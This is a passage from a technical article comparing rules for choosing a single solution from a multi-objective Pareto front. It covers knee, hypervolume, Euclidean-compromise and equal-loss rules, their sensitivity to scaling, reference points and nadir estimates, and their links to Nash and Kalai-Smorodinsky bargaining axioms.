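| Largest volume | (0.333, 0.423) | (0.482, 0.497) |
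| Euclidean compromise | (0.348, 0.410) | (0.482, 0.496) |
| Equal loss | (0.382, 0.382) | (0.489, 0.489) |

Multiplying all gaps by the same factor does not change which gap is largest, so the knee stays at x = 0.25 however flat the front becomes. The squared gap shrinks to at most 0.0006 and hardly affects the box volume. The volume point is therefore almost the same as the Euclidean compromise, and both move towards equal losses.

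On this front, the knee's total loss is only slightly lower than the volume point's, at 0.975 against 0.979. To gain this 0.004, the decision maker accepts a loss of 0.725 on the second objective instead of 0.497. If the two points are far apart, it is worth comparing their total losses before choosing the knee.

### Concave fronts

The three rules give completely different results on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, which bulges away from the utopia point. The curve's five points in the table are enough to show this.

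| Point | Sum of losses | Euclidean distance | Box volume | Distance from the line, sign ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 1.24 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| (0.60, 0.80) | 1.40 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.29 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Manhattan rule selects the two ends of the front. Every point ties on Euclidean distance because the front is a circle around the utopia point. The volume rule selects the middle and ranks the points in exactly the reverse of the Manhattan order, since D is 1 everywhere and the box volume reduces to g²/2. Squaring removes the sign of g, so on this front, points farther from the line on the wrong side have larger boxes.

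On a concave front, a point that meets a rule's condition may be that rule's worst choice, so one also has to compare scores. For example, in the middle of the quarter circle, the losses are equal and the trade-off rate is 1, so all three conditions in the first table hold, but this is the worst point on the front by the Manhattan measure.

A similar mistake occurs when a knee detector ignores which side of the line a point is on. *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* says the boundary-distance method aims to find the maximum convex bulge, but states the criterion as the largest perpendicular distance. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning* (2025), a study of how to estimate the probability that a structure fails, also defines the knee by the maximum perpendicular distance from the line between the ends of the front. Taken literally, this definition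 makes the middle of the quarter circle a knee. The error is easy to miss in active learning, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses the next sample and nobody looks at each front. Keeping the sign of 1 − x − y prevents it.

Whether an end or the middle of the front is the better choice depends on whether one objects more to a poor trade-off or to ignoring some of the objectives. By Chiu and colleagues' reasoning, moving from (0, 1) to the middle isn't worthwhile, because it worsens one objective by 71% of its range and improves the other by only 29%. Braun (2018), in *Scalarized Preferences in Multi-objective Optimization*, instead proposes as an axiom that a rule should never select an end of the front if other points exist, because an end ignores some of the objectives.

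The volume rule satisfies this axiom when the nadir point is the reference, because the ends of the front then have zero volume. As the Lincoln example showed, this guarantee can also force a poor choice.

Braun proves that no rule that adds up separate scores for the objectives can satisfy the axiom on every front. For any such rule, one can construct a concave front on which it picks the ends. For the sum of squares, the front x³ + y³ = 1 from the section on distance is one example. Braun explains that this is consistent with the 1996 note on weighted criteria, which showed that a high enough exponent can reach any point of a concave front. The exponent can be raised to suit a known front, but no exponent fixed in advance suits every front.

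The Euclidean rule selects an end of any front that bulges further than the quarter circle everywhere between its ends. Frommann's concave curve bulges less, and on it the volume rule selects (0.577, 0.545), very near the point the Euclidean rule selects, (0.583, 0.538).

Many fronts are neither convex nor concave throughout. For a front with gaps, Chiu and colleagues find that the Manhattan rule selects a point on the utopia side of the line between the ends if there is one, and otherwise the ends. The three rules can therefore select different points even when a balanced solution exists. On a front consisting of (0, 1), (0.10, 0.85), (0.55, 0.55) and (1, 0), the Manhattan rule selects (0.10, 0.85), the only point on the utopia side. The Euclidean and volume rules both select (0.55, 0.55), which lies slightly on the far side of the line from the utopia point.

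### Three objectives

With three objectives, the rules can choose different solutions even when the ends of the front are symmetric. Suppose the solutions that are best on each objective have losses of (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The plane through them is a + b + c = 2, so the boundary-distance knee is also the solution with the smallest Manhattan distance to the utopia point (0, 0, 0). Three other solutions are available.

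| Solution | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance | Box volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.75) | 0.85 | 0.753 | 0.226 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.35) | 1.05 | 0.606 | 0.275 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.58) | 0.88 | 0.622 | 0.302 |

The Manhattan rule selects (0.05, 0.05, 0.75), which is nearly perfect on two objectives and poor on the third. The Euclidean rule selects the solution whose three losses are equal. The volume rule selects (0.10, 0.20, 0.58), which lies between the other two on every objective, consistent with the order in the two-objective case.

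That order is not guaranteed, however. Suppose the choice is between (0.17, 0.17, 0.66) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.01), with the same three ends.

| Solution | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance | Box volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.17, 0.17, 0.66) | 1.00 | 0.702 | 0.234 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0.01) | 1.01 | 0.707 | 0.248 |

The Manhattan and Euclidean rules both select (0.17, 0.17, 0.66), and the volume rule selects the other solution. With two objectives, this disagreement cannot happen on the utopia side of the line, because the box volume depends only on g and D. With three objectives, the volume also depends on the product of the three losses, which neither distance measures. Agreement between the knee and the Euclidean compromise is therefore weaker evidence about the volume point when there are more than two objectives.

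Rachmilevitch gives a bargaining example in which the order fails for three parties. They divide a prize that is worth 3 to Ann, 2 to Ben and 0.3 to Cem if one of them gets all of it, and proportionally less for a smaller share. The utilitarian solution gives everything to Ann, who values the prize most. The egalitarian solution gives each party a gain of 0.24, which requires giving most of the prize to Cem because he values it least. The Nash solution gives each a third of the prize, so Ben gains 0.67, more than under either of the others. Dividing each party's gain by its maximum removes this failure, because the three parties then become identical. However, the choice between (0.17, 0.17, 0.66) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.01) shows that normalisation does not remove the problem in general.

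Other regularities that hold for two objectives also weaken with three or more. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* shows that, when more outcomes become available to two parties, a solution that maximises a symmetric and strictly concave measure of welfare never lowers both the total gain and the smallest gain, but that every such solution can do so with three or more parties. *On the monotonicity of the compromise set in multicriteria problems* (1999) extends the result that the closest point moves steadily with p to more than two criteria, but only under an added condition that suits problems in production economics.

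The boundary-distance knee also differs from the other two rules because a tilted plane can give it negative weights. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp found weights of −0.024, 0.967 and −0.009 on a front from a control problem for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, so the rule favored higher losses on two of the three objectives. The "knee" it returned was a dominated solution far from the front, whereas the Euclidean rule can never select a dominated solution.

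On this front, replacing the negative weights with zero leads to the solution that is best on the second objective alone, which is an end of the front and not a compromise. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp instead replace the three ends with nearby solutions at which no trade-off exceeds about 20 to 1. The plane through these solutions has weights of 0.031, 0.953 and 0.017, and the knee it gives is a balanced solution on the front.

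## Effects of scaling, reference points and missing solutions

Each of the three rules compares solutions with the ends of the front, the utopia point or the reference point. A change of units, an incomplete front or a measurement error can move these points, and the selected solution can then change even though it and the solutions that scored nearly as well have not moved.

### Changes of units

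Without normalisation, the Euclidean rule can select any of three cars, depending on the unit used for price. With price in thousands of euros and speed in km/h, the BMW is closest to the utopia point, at a distance of 52. With price in euros, the price differences far outweigh the speed differences and the Beetle is closest. With price in millions of euros, the distance depends almost entirely on speed and the Ferrari is closest.

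The table shows the same effect on the example front. In the last column, y is multiplied by 10, as if recorded in units ten times smaller, and the losses are not normalised.

| Rule | x selected before | x selected after |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-distance knee | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Largest volume, reference point rescaled too | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Largest volume, reference point left at (1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.904 |
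| Euclidean compromise | 0.348 | 0.963 |
| Equal loss | 0.382 | 0.839 |
| Smallest Manhattan distance | 0.250 | 1.000 |

The boundary-distance rule picks the same knee after the losses are rescaled, because the line it measures from stretches with the front. The Manhattan rule also picks this point on normalised losses, but on raw losses it picks the end (1, 0), where the sum x + 10y is lowest.

If the reference point changes units along with the loss, the box volume of every solution becomes 10 times as large, so the choice stays the same. The volume rule therefore needs no normalisation, only a reference point in the same units as the losses. If the reference point stays at (1, 1), only points with y below 0.1 have a positive gain on both losses, so the choice jumps to x = 0.904.

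Angles also depend on units. A front with the four solutions (0, 1), (0.1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.1) and (1, 0) bends by 43.7° at the second solution and by 25.6° at the third, so the angle method selects the second. Multiplying y by 10 changes these angles to 6.6° and 19.0°, and the method selects the third. The boundary-distance knee is the second solution in both cases.

Rescaling a loss can move the sharpest bend to a different solution. On the front (x + 0.1)(y + 0.1) = 0.11, the sharpest bend is at (0.232, 0.232) on the normalised losses, but multiplying y by 10 moves it to the point that was (0.949, 0.005). On the example front, the sharpest bend happens to be at the end (0, 1) in any units.

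Researchers disagree on when to normalise objectives. In *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, Mogami and Tanabe (2026) studied algorithms that look for solutions near a target chosen by the user. Of the ten earlier studies they list, four define "near" on normalised objectives and six on raw ones. In one test problem, the front is a straight line from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0), so the second objective's range is ten times the first's. For the target (0.4, 6), the closest point on the front is (0, 5) using raw values and (0.15, 3.5) after normalisation. A comparison of two algorithms can therefore favour the one that defines "near" the same way as the tester.

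Normalisation removes the effect of a change of units, which stretches or shifts an axis, but not the effect of a nonlinear transformation. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, point out that taking the logarithm of one objective can move the equal-loss point along the front. On the example front, suppose that x is a variance and an analyst reports the standard deviation instead. The first loss is then √x, and the front becomes a straight line. All its points tie for the knee, and the volume and Euclidean rules both select the middle of the line, which is x = 0.25 on the old scale. Pareto dominance is unaffected, because it depends only on the order of the values.

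Binois and colleagues mention one remedy, replacing each objective value with its rank among the available designs. Ranks stay the same under any change to the values that keeps their order. However, they depend on which designs are available. For example, testing many similar cheap cars would push the expensive ones further down the price ranking.

### Moving the reference point

The worked examples have so far measured volume from the nadir point (1, 1), but other reference points are possible. Auger and colleagues found only rules of thumb in earlier work for choosing one. Some authors recommended the estimated nadir point, others a point slightly worse than every outcome. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) selected 95 studies for review in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* and still considered it unclear how to set the point, particularly when the decision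 maker has preferences.

On the example front, moving the reference point from (1, 1) to (r, r) shifts the choice towards the knee.

| r | Point with the largest volume |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.423) |
| 1.1 | (0.328, 0.427) |
| 2 | (0.301, 0.451) |
| 10 | (0.262, 0.488) |

The reason appears when the product is multiplied out:

(r − x)(r − y) = r² − r(x + y) + xy

The first term is the same for all solutions. Dividing the rest by r leaves −(x + y) + xy/r, and xy/r vanishes as r grows, so the volume rule approaches the Manhattan rule. For normalised losses, xy lies between 0 and 1, so even at finite r the two rules agree on any pair of solutions whose sums x + y differ by more than 1/r.

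The shift is gentle here because the front is convex. On the concave quarter circle x² + y² = 1, the volume rule selects the middle, (0.707, 0.707), as long as r is below about 1.207. Above that, it selects an end, since the Manhattan rule favors the ends of a concave front. With r = 1.2, the volume is 0.243 at the middle and 0.240 at the ends. With r = 1.3, it is 0.352 at the middle and 0.390 at the ends. Both values of r are ordinary settings, and a user could not tell from the output that a small change in r reverses the choice.

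Moving the reference point along only one objective has a stronger effect, because a distant reference value makes that objective nearly irrelevant. With the reference point at (1, 10), the gain on y lies between 9 and 10 for all solutions, so it hardly distinguishes them, and the rule selects (0.003, 0.945). With the reference point at (10, 1), it selects the end of the front, (1, 0).

This can happen by accident when the reference point comes from the worst value over all feasible solutions, which is how Paparella and colleagues define the nadir. Suppose we add a fifth car that costs a million euros and reaches 120 km/h. The Beetle dominates it, but it still raises the reference price to a million euros. The gains are then 950,000 euros and 90 km/h for the BMW, and 900,000 euros and 112 km/h for the Ferrari, so the Ferrari has the largest volume. The same happens with any fifth car at this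 speed that costs more than about 305,000 euros. The Euclidean rule also switches to the Ferrari if it normalises with this range. The boundary-distance knee is still the BMW, because the line runs only through the Beetle and the Ferrari.

A distant reference point has a different effect on whole sets of solutions. *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022) compares four sets of 66 solutions on a flat front with three objectives.

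| Reference value r | Set with the largest hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.05 | Interior solutions only |
| 1.06 to 1.29 | Evenly spread solutions |
| 1.30 to 6.08 | Mainly solutions on the edges |
| 6.09 to 10 | Only solutions on the edges |

A solution on the edge of a set covers a region that the others do not reach, and this region grows as the reference point moves further away. When the volume is measured for one solution alone, a distant reference point instead favours a low total loss. A reference point that suits comparing algorithms may therefore be a poor one for picking a solution. Ishibuchi and colleagues advise repeating the comparison with several reference points, such as 1.2 and 2.0. The same check takes almost no computation for a single choice and would reveal the jump on the quarter circle.

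### Cutting off part of the front

A computed front may be missing its ends. Suppose a search on the example front stops early and finds nothing beyond x = 0.64. The worst x is then 0.64 and the best y is 0.20, so the new normalised losses are u = x/0.64 and v = (y − 0.20)/0.80. Substituting y = 1 − √x gives v = 1 − √u, the same formula as the original front. The remaining piece is a rescaled copy of the whole front, so each rule selects the corresponding point on it.

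| Rule | Whole front | Without x above 0.64 | Without x below 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | (0.250, 0.500) | (0.160, 0.600) | (0.360, 0.400) |
| Largest volume | (0.333, 0.423) | (0.213, 0.538) | (0.420, 0.352) |
| Euclidean compromise | (0.348, 0.410) | (0.223, 0.528) | (0.425, 0.348) |

After either cut, every rule selects a different point, even though its choice from the whole front is still available. Cutting the left end at 0.04 removes only 4% of the range of x, but it moves all three choices because the front is so steep there. Bargaining theory has an axiom that rules out this dependence on unchosen options.

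The dependence comes from the moving anchors, not the formulas. If the analyst keeps the reference point at (1, 1) in the original units, the volume rule still selects (0.333, 0.423) after both cuts. The Euclidean compromise also stays the same if the utopia point and the two ranges are fixed. Anchors are easy to fix when they have an independent meaning, such as a legal limit on emissions or the performance of the current product. The boundary-distance knee can still move unless the analyst also fixes its line.

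Hypervolume-based algorithms can leave out the ends of a front even when they find the set with the largest hypervolume. Auger and colleagues proved that on some fronts no finite reference point keeps both ends in the best set, although many researchers had believed that a point slightly worse than the nadir would. The left end of the example front is such a case. If the leftmost solution moves from (0, 1) to the right by a tiny distance d, the strip that only it covers becomes narrower by d but taller by √d. For small d, √d is much larger than d, so a small enough move always adds volume. In an experiment by Ishibuchi and colleagues with nine solutions on a convex front, the near-optimal set crowded towards the centre and contained neither end, even with the reference point at (2, 2).

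### The nadir point with three or more objectives

The nadir point consists of the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front. These values can be read from the solutions that are best on each single objective when there are two objectives, but with three, the worst value of an objective may belong to a solution that is not best on any of them.

*Nadir Values* (Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, 2000) illustrates this with a small network problem. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the nodes of a network without forming a loop, and here each link has three costs. Eight trees are Pareto-optimal, and their utopia point is (4, 3, 2). The table also gives the trees' Manhattan distances, normalised once with the true nadir and once with an estimate of it.

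| Costs of the tree | Distance, true nadir (11, 8, 7) | Distance, estimated nadir (11, 7, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 7, 7) | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| (5, 6, 6) | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| (6, 5, 5) | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| (6, 8, 3) | 1.49 | 1.74 |
| (7, 3, 7) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| (7, 7, 2) | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| (8, 5, 4) | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| (11, 3, 6) | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The estimate comes from a pay-off table, the usual shortcut. This method minimises each objective separately, evaluates the resulting solutions on all the objectives, and takes the worst value in each column. Here the solutions are (4, 7, 7), (7, 7, 2) and one of the two trees with a second cost of 3. None of them has a second cost of 8, because that value belongs to (6, 8, 3), a compromise between the first and third costs. The estimate is therefore (11, 7, 7), or (7, 7, 7) if the table uses (7, 3, 7) for the second objective.

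An error of one unit in the nadir changes the Manhattan choice from (7, 7, 2) to (6, 5, 5). The Euclidean and volume rules select (6, 5, 5) with all three versions of the nadir. The boundary-distance knee does not use the nadir, but it depends on which of two tied trees, (7, 3, 7) or (11, 3, 6), represents the second objective. With (7, 3, 7), the tree farthest below the plane is (6, 5, 5). With (11, 3, 6), it is (7, 3, 7), which is hardly a compromise because it has the lowest possible second cost.

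The shortcut can also overestimate the nadir. If two designs tie on the objective being minimised, the search may return the dominated one, which is worse on at least one other objective. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl note that errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large. The documentation of DESDEO, a software framework for multi-objective optimisation, warns that its pay-off estimate "can be very inaccurate for the nadir". Some users will not know that the value is an estimate. For example, *Generalized Normal Constraint (GNC)* (2026) introduces the pay-off version as the pseudo-nadir but then calls it the nadir.

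Estimating the nadir from the worst values in the current list of solutions is no safer. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) describes two ways a new solution can change a component of the nadir. It may dominate the solution with the worst value, or it may have an even worse value but be good enough on the other objectives to join the front. In the network, discovering a tree with costs (6, 7, 3) would remove (6, 8, 3) and lower the nadir's second component from 8 to 7.

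Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl give an exact method for finding the nadir point with three objectives. It drops one objective at a time, finds the front for the other two, collects the solutions and removes any that are dominated when all three objectives are considered. They prove that the worst value of each objective among the remaining solutions gives the true nadir. In the network, dropping the second cost adds (6, 8, 3) to the collection, because no other tree is at least as good on both the first and third costs. The method needs complete two-objective fronts, which may take a long time to compute when each evaluation is a long simulation.

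In *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation* (2024), Zheng and Wang (not the pair who wrote the recommender tutorial) use a two-level search to find the worst value of one objective. The lower level finds the best solution for a given weighting of the other objectives, and the upper level adjusts that weighting to make the objective left out of it as bad as possible. The user also sets a limit on how much one objective may worsen per unit of improvement in another. Zheng and Wang argue that a decision maker would see little difference between a Pareto-optimal solution with a huge trade-off and an inferior one. The resulting nadir depends partly on this limit, and so on a preference.

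### Ends with extreme trade-offs

A remote end of the front can change the selection even after dominated solutions are removed. Suppose the million-euro car reached 233 km/h instead of 120. It would cost 900,000 euros more than the Ferrari and be only 1 km/h faster, but no car would dominate it. It would become the fast end of the front and cause all three rules to select the Ferrari instead of the BMW.

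Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp replace such ends with "non-extreme individual minima": for each objective, the best solution whose trade-offs all stay within a limit L. The ordinary minimum of an objective is the point where a plane perpendicular to that objective's axis first touches the set of possible outcomes. Their method tilts the plane by a small angle, so that it touches at a point where a worthwhile improvement on the other objectives is no longer possible with only a tiny loss on this one. With two objectives, a tilt of 3° limits the trade-off to 1/tan 3°, or about 19 to 1.

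The method first minimises each of the n objectives separately to learn their ranges. It then minimises n weighted sums, each with a large weight on one objective and small weights on the others, so it takes twice as many optimisations as finding the ordinary ends of the front. The weights must account for the ranges. On a test problem whose outcomes form a ball, a tilt of 10° removed the extreme regions as intended. Stretching the ball to semi-axes of 1, 3 and 9 spoiled the result, and normalising the objectives restored it.

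The limit also affects fronts without outliers. On the example front, a limit of 20 to 1 moves the left end from (0, 1) to (0.0006, 0.975) and the knee from (0.250, 0.500) to (0.263, 0.488). A limit of 2.5 to 1 has the same effect as the cut at x = 0.04.

With three objectives, the ordinary ends can cause worse problems, because the plane through them may give an objective a negative weight. In the following example, the first three solutions are the ends, and the plane through them is −2a + 6b + 5c = 4.

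| Solution | a | b | c | −2a + 6b + 5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Best on b | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Best on c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Compromise | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Dominated | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The solution that is best on a is also good on b and c, so a plane through it and the others must have a negative weight on a. A high loss on a then counts as an advantage. The last solution lies farthest below the plane, although the compromise is better on all three losses.

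In the control problem for heating, ventilation and air conditioning described earlier, the dominated "knee" had objective values of about 2,978, 3.6 and 3,189, outside the range of the plotted front. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp chose this problem because large parts of its front are extremely steep or flat. They repaired the ends with a tilt of 3°. Only 186 of the 1,520 computed front points lay within the box that the new ends define, so more than 87% of the computation went to trade-offs that the 3° limit rules out.

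This is strong evidence that the ordinary ends of a front can make the knee rule fail, because a dominated choice is wrong whatever the user's preferences. The evidence for the repair is weaker, because it comes from one front and one tilt. Binois and colleagues describe a simpler option, which replaces the nadir with the worst value the user would accept for each objective. Both remedies require a person to make a judgement that the rules were meant to make unnecessary.

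### Uneven spacing and noise

Once the anchors are fixed, a solution's gap, distance and box volume do not depend on its neighbours, so uneven spacing can only prevent a rule from reaching its exact optimum. On 11 points evenly spaced in y, the knee is (0.25, 0.50) and the other two rules select (0.36, 0.40). On 11 points evenly spaced in x, all three select (0.30, 0.45). The rules may therefore agree on a short list only because it has few points in the middle.

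Other scores change when the neighbouring solutions change, as the earlier sections showed for angles and exclusive contributions. *pymoo* (2020), which describes a Python library for multi-objective optimisation, offers a trade-off measure for finding knees. The measure is defined relative to the available solutions, so adding or deleting some can alter the scores of the others.

Noise affects all three rules because their scores are about equally flat around their best points. On the example front, the score is within 1% of its optimum for x between 0.20 and 0.30 under the knee rule, between 0.28 and 0.39 under the volume rule, and between 0.30 and 0.40 under the Euclidean rule. A 1% error in the scores can therefore move any of the choices by about 0.05.

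Errors in the anchors affect every solution's score. The table shows the selected x when one extreme value of y is wrong by 0.05 and the rest of the front is exact.

| Error | Knee | Largest volume | Euclidean compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Best y measured as −0.05 instead of 0 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.351 |
| Worst y measured as 1.05 instead of 1 | 0.227 | 0.315 | 0.333 |

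The first error does not affect the volume rule, which never uses the utopia point. This is an advantage when measurements are noisy, since the lowest of many noisy values is usually lower than the true minimum. The knee moves equally in both cases because only the slope of its line matters. Repeating the selection on several noisy versions of the data shows how much each choice varies, and a range of x often reflects this uncertainty better than a single point.

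### Objectives that count one concern twice

A delivery company might list both average delivery time and average customer waiting time as objectives. If the two always rise and fall together, the company counts one concern twice. On the example front, this means minimising (x, x, y) or (x, y, y) instead of (x, y).

| Rule | x and y | x counted twice | y counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Manhattan distance | (0.250, 0.500) | (0.063, 0.750) | (1, 0) |
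| Largest volume | (0.333, 0.423) | (0.200, 0.553) | (0.500, 0.293) |
| Euclidean compromise | (0.348, 0.410) | (0.250, 0.500) | (0.466, 0.318) |
| Equal loss | (0.382, 0.382) | (0.382, 0.382) | (0.382, 0.382) |

Normalisation cannot prevent the effect of duplicated objectives, because each copy is scaled correctly. The copies act as a weight of 2 on one concern, which affects the Manhattan rule most. The equal-loss point does not move, because it depends only on the largest loss and a copy's loss never exceeds the original's.

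Adding an exact copy of an objective also leaves the boundary-distance knee unchanged. With x listed twice, the ends are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Many planes pass through these points, but in all of them the two weights on x add up to the weight on y, so the knee remains (0.250, 0.500).

Objectives that are near-copies of each other are more dangerous. If the ends are (0, 0.02, 1), (0.01, 0, 0.97) and (1, 1, 0), the plane through them has weights of 1.68, −0.68 and 1.01. The negative weight comes from differences of a few hundredths, which could easily be noise. Merging objectives that move together removes both problems if it is done before applying any rule, but someone still has to decide how closely two objectives must agree to be merged.

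## The preferences each rule builds in

Chiu and colleagues list among the advantages of the Manhattan rule that it "needs no prior information" and doesn't require a decision maker to supply preference values. But they also proved that the rule is a weighted sum, with weights set by the objectives' ranges. The cars on offer span 97,000 euros and 112 km/h, so the rule values each extra km/h at 866 euros, a figure the buyer never sees. Going from the Beetle to the BMW costs 522 euros per extra km/h, so the rule selects the BMW, even for a buyer who would pay only 300 euros per km/h and should take the Beetle.

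Braun describes rules without adjustable weights as assuming that all objectives are equally important. "Equally important" can mean several things, and economists have worked out the differences between these meanings for situations where people have to share something.

### Objectives in the place of people

Bargaining theory studies how people should divide the gains from an agreement. A bargaining problem consists of the possible outcomes, with each party's utility for each one, and a disagreement point, which gives the utilities if the talks fail. With normalised gains as utilities, the knee, the volume point and the equal-loss point are all bargaining solutions, and the Euclidean compromise also has a counterpart in bargaining theory. John Nash proposed maximising the product of gains in 1950. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gave axioms for a solution that Howard Raiffa had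 suggested in 1953. Dhillon and Mertens studied maximising the sum of normalised utilities, known as relative utilitarianism, in 1999.

| Rule | Counterpart | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Manhattan distance | Relative utilitarian solution | Largest sum of normalised gains |
| Largest volume | Nash solution | Largest product of gains over disagreement |
| Equal loss | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Every party gets the same fraction of its best possible gain |
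| Euclidean compromise | Yu's solution with p = 2 | Smallest sum of squared regrets |

With two objectives, the first row also covers the boundary-distance knee. Bargaining theorists use the name "equal loss" for a different solution, which equalises raw losses without normalising them.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, from the utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-loss solutions, which treat them as real quantities, such as willingness to pay. The Manhattan rule adds gains as if they were comparable, but only normalisation makes them so.

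The Nash solution can be closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian solution, depending partly on how quickly returns diminish. In an example by Rachmilevitch, two parties divide a pie, and their utilities are their shares raised to the powers α and β. The Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian one if α + β is below 1 and closer to the egalitarian one if it is above 1. So when returns diminish strongly, as with a square root for one party and a cube root for the other, the point with the largest product is closer to the point with the largest sum than to the egalitarian one.

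### Why Nash's axioms force the product

Nalebuff states Nash's four axioms for two parties whose disagreement point is (0, 0):

- Efficiency: the solution is Pareto-optimal.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number multiplies that party's result by the same number and changes nothing else.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the set of outcomes unchanged, both get the same utility.
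- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

Only the product of the gains satisfies all four. The proof is easy to follow on the example front, a = 1 − b², where the gains are a = 1 − x and b = 1 − y.

1. At the largest-volume point, the gains are 0.667 and 0.577. The tangent there meets the axes at a = 1.333 and b = 1.155, which are twice the point's coordinates, so the point is the midpoint of the tangent.
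2. The set of outcomes is convex, so it lies inside the triangle between the tangent and the two axes.
3. Dividing a by 1.333 and b by 1.155 makes this triangle symmetric. Efficiency and symmetry then require the solution (0.5, 0.5) for the triangle, and scale invariance converts it back to (0.667, 0.577).
4. Shrinking the triangle to the original set removes only outcomes that the solution did not choose. By independence, the choice stays the same.

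The second step needs a convex set. In bargaining between people, lotteries can justify this assumption, since two parties who cannot agree on one of two outcomes can toss a coin. But tossing a coin between the Beetle and the Ferrari does not produce a car with a medium price and a medium speed. Nash's argument therefore does not cover concave fronts or short lists of options, although the volume rule still returns an answer in those cases.

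### Reference points taken from the front

Nash's independence axiom assumes that the disagreement point stays the same when options are removed. Braun proves that the volume rule satisfies the axiom when the nadir point stays the same, but removing a solution can move the nadir point.

Suppose the dealer sells the Beetle, the BMW, the Ferrari and a fourth car that costs 70,000 euros and reaches 225 km/h. The BMW is 50,000 euros cheaper and 90 km/h faster than the nadir (100,000 euros and 120 km/h), which gives it the largest volume. If the Beetle sells out, the worst speed on the front becomes the BMW's 210 km/h, so the BMW's volume falls to zero and the rule selects the 70,000-euro car. With a fixed reference of 100,000 euros and 120 km/h, the rule would still select the BMW.

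Braun gives a practical reason for wanting independence in engineering. After the optimisation has finished, some designs for an aircraft wing may turn out to be impossible to manufacture. If the chosen design can still be made, there seems to be no reason to change it.

A different formula cannot solve this problem. If a rule selects one point using only the front, ignores the units and zero points of the objectives, and treats symmetric fronts symmetrically, it must select (0.5, 0.5) on the straight front y = 1 − x. If we remove all points with x above 0.6, the remaining piece is a rescaled and shifted copy of the whole front, so the rule must select its midpoint, (0.3, 0.7). This violates independence, because (0.5, 0.5) is still available. To also satisfy independence, a rule needs outside information, such as a disagreement point or a fixed exchange rate between the objectives. Nash's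 theorem assumes a given disagreement point, whereas an automatic volume rule computes its reference point from the front.

The choice of reference point can also change who gets more. In an example by Nalebuff, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, Abe is full after two thirds, and neither gets any if they disagree. The Nash solution, measured from the disagreement point, gives each of them half. But every Pareto-optimal division gives Bea at least a third, since Abe has no use for the last third. The nadir point therefore starts Bea at a third, and the largest box measured from there gives her two thirds and Abe one third. Nalebuff arrives at the same division by applying Nash's axioms to the parties' sacrifices from their ideal outcomes instead of their gains.

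### The axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that a party not end up worse off if the most it can get rises or stays the same for every utility the other party might get, and the other party's best possible result does not change. As Rachmilevitch summarises in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, among solutions that satisfy the three shared axioms, only the Nash solution satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity.

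In this example, a front consists of two straight lines that join the corner (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 1) and (1, 0). A technical advance moves the corner to (0.02, 0.32) and leaves the ends in place. The lowest attainable y is now lower for every x between the ends.

| Rule | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-distance knee | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.02, 0.32) |
| Largest volume | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.02, 0.32) |
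| Euclidean compromise | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.096, 0.295) |
| Equal loss | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.246, 0.246) |

Only the equal-loss rule satisfies the axiom here. Under the other three rules, the second loss rises even though the advance made lower values possible. If a person bore the second loss, they could reasonably complain.

Braun applies a similar axiom to engineering, arguing that decisions should reward technical progress, such as engines that deliver more power on less fuel. But rewarding progress on each objective separately matters mainly when different teams are responsible for different objectives. Most people who care equally about both losses would welcome the volume rule's new choice, which reduces the first by 0.23 and increases the second by 0.07.

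### Axioms for the Euclidean compromise

Voorneveld and van den Nouweland prove in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution* that choosing the point with the smallest straight-line distance to the utopia point is the only rule that satisfies a set of six axioms. The theorem covers convex sets with any number of objectives, with distance measured in the original units.

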